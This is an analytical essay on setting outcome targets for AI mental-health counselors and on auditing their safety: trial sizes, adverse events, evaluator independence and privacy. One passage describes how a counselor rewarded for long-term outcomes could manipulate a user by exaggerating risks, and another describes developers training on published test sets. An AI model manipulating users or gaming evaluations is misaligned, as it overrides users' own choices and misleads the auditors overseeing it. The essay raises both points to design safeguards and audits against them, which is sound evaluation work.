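| PHQ-9 at the start | Weight on symptom relief | Weight on well-being and goals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Omar) | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 0 |

Using the starting score keeps the counselor from changing its own target along the way. The service could recalculate v every three months, so the target shifts toward well-being as a person recovers. This weight defines success, but the counselor can still choose its methods. In trials of Positive Affect Treatment, working on good experiences also reduced symptoms.

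The rule does not suit everyone with a severe illness. The PHQ-9 does not cover psychosis or mania, so a clinician would have to help set the target for people with either. People who have lived with an illness for decades may care more about work and friends than about a lower score, which is the idea behind personal recovery. They should be able to choose work and friends as their target.

The limits should vary as well. Cooper and colleagues liken products that guarantee relief for a specific condition to over-the-counter drugs or primary care. They liken products that promise healthy people a general improvement to nutritional supplements or yoga instructors. The experts' main concerns about the first group were safety, effectiveness and unequal access. With the second, they worried more that people would use the product in place of clinical care, friends or self-care. A well-being counselor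 for healthy people therefore needs an especially strict limit on how much it replaces human contact.

For minors, the formula could include the time limits in California's new law as constraints, along with a stricter limit on dependence. The 2025 Model Spec already let OpenAI set rules by age that neither app developers nor users could override. A teenager's own goals should still count, but she should not be able to turn off these protections by choosing a different mode.

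### Whose idea of a good life?

Ruan and colleagues cite global studies in which people in nearly every culture valued the same broad parts of life, such as relationships, health and meaning. People who agree on that list can still disagree about which parts to sacrifice for others. Nadia, who cares for her father, may decide that looking after him matters more than her free weekends. That choice might keep her WHO-5 score low, and a counselor rewarded only for that score would keep recommending the day center.

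Including the user's own goals in the formula gives her some say in what the counselor aims at, and she could also set w herself. But the developer cannot accept every goal. Someone with an eating disorder may want above all to lose weight, and a counselor rewarded for progress toward that goal would help them do it. Clinicians would have to exclude such goals, so the specification cannot be neutral about what is good for people. The most a developer can do is keep the exclusions few, publish them and let users and outside groups contest them. Ruan and colleagues similarly want affected people to help set weights and thresholds, so that the company does not decide alone.

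### Paternalism and consent

A counselor that aims at someone's long-term good may start to put its judgment above his. Under OpenAI's current principles, a model may suggest that the man with the furious resignation letter wait until morning, but it may not treat its prediction that he will regret sending it as his decision. The formula contains no such restraint. It would reward the counselor for exaggerating the risks of resigning if that made him stay and he was happier three months later.

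An outcome target therefore also needs rules of conduct. The counselor should be truthful, give its reasons and help with the letter if he still wants to send it. Anderson and colleagues would use training to set explicit limits on manipulation. They also want the AI to explain any pushback briefly in terms of the user's own goals, and to let the user overrule it or switch modes. This is also practical, because people tend to resist heavy-handed advice. Anderson and colleagues admit that letting users choose a mode does not remove all paternalism, because labels and default settings also steer people. If a company calls one mode "well-being", the ordinary one may seem like the unhealthy choice.

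The well-being mode would also need consent to contact people months later and ask about their private lives. Critics worry that this would lead to surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimize for engagement without anyone auditing its long-term effects. Their reply is fair only if the new data does not simply add to what a company already collects. Someone in despair can't be expected to weigh a privacy policy, so the service should ask for consent at a calmer time and make it easy to withdraw.

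Other people affected by the counseling never consent to it. If Nadia's counselor persuades her to demand more from her brother, part of the burden falls on him, but the formula has no term for it. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints for such harms. A developer could hardly survey everyone its users talk about, so it would need rules for the counselor's replies, such as not condemning someone after hearing only one side.

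### Medical claims and tools with one job

A company could use a "well-being" target to sell treatment without proving that it works. Experts told Cooper and colleagues that makers of supplement-like products may profit when users wrongly believe they are getting clinical benefits. The experts wanted each company to state exactly what benefit it guarantees, and for whom.

The formula needs a similar distinction between monitoring symptoms and treating them. Checking that users' symptoms do not get worse is a safety measure and does not imply that the product treats depression. But giving symptom relief a weight of 1 for severely depressed users makes treatment the aim, whatever the company calls the product. A company should offer that version only if it is prepared to meet the standard of evidence for a medical treatment. Otherwise it should guide those users to clinical care.

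Some people would reject the broad target and have a tool do one clinical job well, just as a sleeping pill is expected to improve sleep and not friendships. A narrow target is easier to measure, and it leaves the company less room to impose its idea of a good life. The experts Cooper and colleagues consulted also favored tools with proven "active ingredients", such as CBT techniques, and thought it more responsible to guarantee that these work for the user than just to offer them. None considered a tool with no identifiable active ingredients an example of responsible design.

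This argument is convincing for a chatbot built to treat a diagnosed disorder. Its developers can make a symptom score the main target, as long as the limits on missed crises, dependence and lost contact stay in place. The argument works less well for general-purpose assistants, because they have no single clinical use. The same person may ask ChatGPT about a panic attack one day and a quarrel with her sister another, and a symptom score would be a poor guide to the second conversation.

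## How an AI counselor could be audited

A developer can set sensible limits on harm and still release a counselor that exceeds them, so someone has to check the finished product. A full audit would combine several checks:

| Check | When | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Before release | Replies that flatter users or miss signs of danger |
| Randomized comparison groups | After release | Whether the counselor itself makes a difference |
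| Follow-up, including people who quit | After three months or more | Gains that fade, and harm among people who left |
| Deterioration by subgroup | At each follow-up | Groups, such as teenagers, that do worse than average |
| Adverse event reports | Continuously | Rare and serious harm, such as suicide attempts |
| Check of the questionnaires | Before comparing groups | Scores that mean different things to different people |
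| Repeat tests | After every model update | Problems that a change has introduced |

### Simulated conversations before release

Simulated users let auditors test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but developers can train on a published set such as VERA-MH's. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps some of its tasks private and checks whether models do worse on them. Auditors of an AI counselor could do the same by publishing 80 simulated users and keeping 20 secret. If a model did much better with the published 80, its developer probably trained on them.

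Auditors should also test what people do after a chatbot raises an alarm. In Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers simulated psychiatric crises on test accounts. With two apps designed for schools, Alongside and Sonar, a person reached the account's guardian by phone within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

### How many people a trial needs

By the trial-size formula used earlier, researchers need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference on the WHO-5, if the standard deviation is 20 (d = 0.25). An event that each person either has or doesn't have needs a different formula. For the same 80% chance, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

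(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. If a counselor doubled the rate of suicide attempts from 1 to 2 in 1,000, that is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points on the WHO-5 | 250 |
| Deterioration in 10% of people instead of 5% | 430 |
| An event in 2% of people instead of 1% | 2,300 |
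| An event in 2 per 1,000 people instead of 1 | 23,500 |

The maker of a small product can therefore show that it helps users long before showing that it is safe. In a trial with 250 people per group, there is a 61% chance that none of the counselor's users would attempt suicide, even if the counselor doubled the rate of attempts.

Combining existing trials does not yet provide enough participants. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Sohn and colleagues of 38 chatbot trials that measured depression, with 7,401 participants. If half of them used chatbots, each group had about 3,700 people, less than a sixth of the number needed.

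### Comparison groups and people who quit

A developer can run a trial of a public app by giving new applicants access in random order, since taking the app away from half its current users would be impractical. Some people in the comparison group will use ChatGPT or another app while they wait, so researchers should ask about this. The trial then compares the app with what people would do without it, which is the comparison a health service needs.

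The analysis has to include everyone assigned to the counselor, even those who quit on the first day. Losing track of people matters especially when an event is rare. In the large trial above, researchers would expect about 24 suicide attempts without the counselor and 47 with it. If 35% of the counselor's users stopped responding, as in the Kai trial, researchers would lose track of about 8,200 people. If one in 350 of them attempted suicide, researchers would miss about 23 attempts, which is the entire difference the trial was meant to detect. With participants' consent, they could fill some of these gaps from hospital and death records.

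Follow-up must also last long enough to show whether benefits persist. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety at three months.

### Who gets worse, and what their answers mean

Auditors need enough people in each subgroup they want to examine. If one user in ten is a teenager, a trial that needs 430 teenagers per group must enroll 4,300 users per group, unless it recruits extra teenagers. Checking many subgroups, like testing many outcomes in the Flourish trial, also makes false positives more likely. With 20 separate subgroups and no real harm in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. Auditors should name a few important subgroups in advance and check any other surprising result in new data.

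A questionnaire can also mean different things to different groups. Suppose people in two countries feel equally well, but in one of them the translation of "cheerful" suggests being loud, so people there answer that question one step lower. Their WHO-5 scores will be 4 points lower as a result. Researchers check for this problem by testing for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same overall well-being tend to answer each question the same way, whichever group they belong to.

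Even separate trials within each country can mislead if a question detects improvement well in one country but poorly in the other, because the counselor will then seem to help people in the second country less. Auditors should also check whether the counselor's users and the control group understand the questions the same way, since months of conversation with the counselor could change how users interpret them.

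### How trials record adverse events

An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Many researchers do not report how they look for such events. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies of self-guided programs for young people. Only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, and 8 reported them as an outcome. A trial of the therapy chatbot XiaoE with 148 students did neither.

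Research on newer chatbots has the same weakness. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found little systematic monitoring. The failures those studies documented included missed suicidal thoughts and inaccurate clinical information. No study in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot, but this is only mildly reassuring because systematic monitoring is rare and many of those studies did not report adverse events at all.

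*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a better approach. Researchers asked participants in both the app group and the control group to report any harmful health event, related to the app or not, and reviewed the reports every week. Of the 322 people with the app, 37.0% reported at least one, compared with 38.3% of the 209 in the control group. Without that comparison, the 37.0% might have looked alarming.

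None of these events was serious. But when none of n people has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is about 9 in 1,000 for 322 people.

Auditors also need a clear definition of an adverse event. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* defines it as any unintended worsening of a patient's mental state, such as stronger psychotic symptoms, increased suicide risk, or greater anxiety and agitation. In that study, a facilitator watched each session and could notify the patient's psychiatrist. An app has no facilitator, so its developer would have to ask users regularly about such changes. The developer should also ask about dependence, lost friendships and delayed treatment, which a definition based on mental state could miss.

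Automatic safety alerts are a poor substitute for these questions. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert, but clinicians found none serious enough to require a phone call. The researchers had deliberately made the detector very sensitive, so the number of alerts is a weak measure of how many people came to harm.

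### What researchers know about harm

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) covers 119 papers and lists 22 kinds of harm, from emotional dependence to the loss of support when a service suddenly shuts down. The list comes from just 32 of the papers, which present arguments and not new data, and Diel and colleagues call this work speculative.

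| Subject | Papers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments, editorials and narrative reviews |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 studies of replies to invented messages |
| Overreliance on AI for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | 19 studies of correlations at a single point in time |
| Psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers and one test of replies |

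Like benchmarks, the studies that tested chatbots with invented messages show that chatbots can respond badly, but not how often real users get bad replies or whether those users ignore them.

As with heavy use, distress may cause dependence as well as result from it. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

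Diel and colleagues point out that randomized trials designed to study harm are often unethical. That objection is weaker for a product already on sale, because participants could download it anyway. Their review left out research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### Testing again after each update

A developer can change a counselor by altering the model, its instructions, its memory or its safety filters. Auditors can rerun simulated conversations after every change, but a three-month trial each time would be impractical. For major updates, the developer could keep a random share of users on the old version for three months. It would need about 1,570 people on each version to detect a 2-point fall in average WHO-5 scores. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the update early.

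Serious events are usually too rare for a company to compare one update with the next. It could combine events across several versions, but then one dangerous update could go unnoticed among harmless ones.

### What outside evaluators need

Outsiders can do few of these checks without the developer's cooperation. Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its evaluation of how models respond to people in crisis. The companies gave it privileged access to study how their chatbot apps differ from the interface that software developers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such agreements cover access, information security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Without legal protection, researchers who probe a model for faults could face threats of a lawsuit from its developer.

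Transluce also published a disclosure of its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the standard calls for:

- freedom to put any question to the model and, ideally, access to its internal workings
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
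- control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented

SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, explains how it complies. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal affects the conclusions.

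A disclosure of this kind covers only one evaluation. A company could give an evaluator excellent access this year and refuse it after the next update. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources they needed were at most partly independent. Auditors of a counselor would also need a record of every update and follow-up data on users, neither of which a one-time test of a model requires.

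### When the tested version differs from the app

Evaluators often test models through the developer interface, while most people use an app with extra instructions and filters. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each way, and counted how often the models answered directly.

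| | Developer interface | App |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| Questions with very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| All questions, Gemini only | 71.0% | 76.7% |

These results seem to conflict with Transluce's finding that apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, because the two studies measured different things. Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers to single questions, which can be good answers, for example when someone asks for advice about suicidal thoughts. Transluce scored 14 behaviors over whole conversations. An app's filters may block a blunt question about suicide methods but do little when the danger emerges gradually.

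Auditors should test both versions, because other companies build their own products on the developer interface. They should also use some accounts with long histories. Diel and colleagues note that past chats and personalization can change how a model replies to real users, but Cantor and colleagues turned off memory where they could.

### Privacy limits

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats from a set period and gave Transluce only anonymized patterns, according to Axios. Transluce also released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Sharing only patterns protects users, but outsiders can't read the original chats to check whether the patterns leave out something important.

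Evaluators could instead write an analysis for the company to run on its own servers, and receive only the totals. To protect users' identities, the company might withhold any count below 10. But if 8 of a product's 4,000 teenage users attempted suicide, a rate of 2 in 1,000, the company would withhold that count too. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine these small counts inside the company. Users could also choose to donate their conversations, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

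Diel and colleagues warn that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not automatically cover chatbots, even those sold for mental health support. Audit agreements therefore need their own rules on who may see the data and when they must delete it.

### What a developer should publish

Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, compared Woebot's public information with their checklist. The company said that outside assessors checked its privacy compliance every year, but it was unclear who they were. It also gave no figures on how accurate Woebot's responses were. A useful audit report would include at least the following:

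| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model, instructions, memory settings, dates, and whether testers used the app |
| Simulated conversations | A separate result for each behavior, including false alarms |
| Trials | Numbers assigned and followed up, with results for both groups |
| Deterioration | Share of people who got worse in each group and in each subgroup named in advance |
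| Adverse events | Definition, method of collection, counts in both groups, and the highest rate the data cannot rule out |
| Independence | Who ran the tests, who paid, and what the developer could remove |

### Costs and objections for small developers

A small developer could fairly object that it can't afford all this. At a hypothetical $50 to recruit and follow each participant, a 500-person trial to measure benefit would cost $25,000, and a 47,000-person trial to detect rare harm would cost $2.35 million.

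Audits that demand too much could also leave users with less tested products. Cooper and colleagues report that before Woebot, most companies that sought FDA approval for digital mental health tools, such as video games for people with ADHD, went bankrupt during the process or soon after. They attribute Woebot's closure partly to competition from language-model tools that did not seek approval. Auditing only chatbots built for mental health could, like Nevada's law, push users toward general-purpose assistants.

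Regulators could instead make the requirements grow with the number of users. A counselor that causes one extra serious event per 1,000 users would harm 2 people if it has 2,000 users and 100,000 if it has 100 million. Large companies can do the most harm, and they also have enough users for a large trial. A small company could run simulated conversations and a trial with a few hundred people, and investigate each serious event. It should not advertise its product as proven safe on that evidence.

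Small companies could also pool their data. Twenty trials with 1,200 people per group would together have 24,000 per group, enough to detect a doubling in the rate of adverse events from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The companies would all have to define and collect these events the same way, and the combined rate could still hide one dangerous product among nineteen safe ones.

Developers may also worry that honest reporting will make them look bad. A company that asks every user about harm might report adverse events in 37% of them, while a competitor that never asks reports none. Regulators and payers could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to ask the same questions and comparing each product with its own control group.
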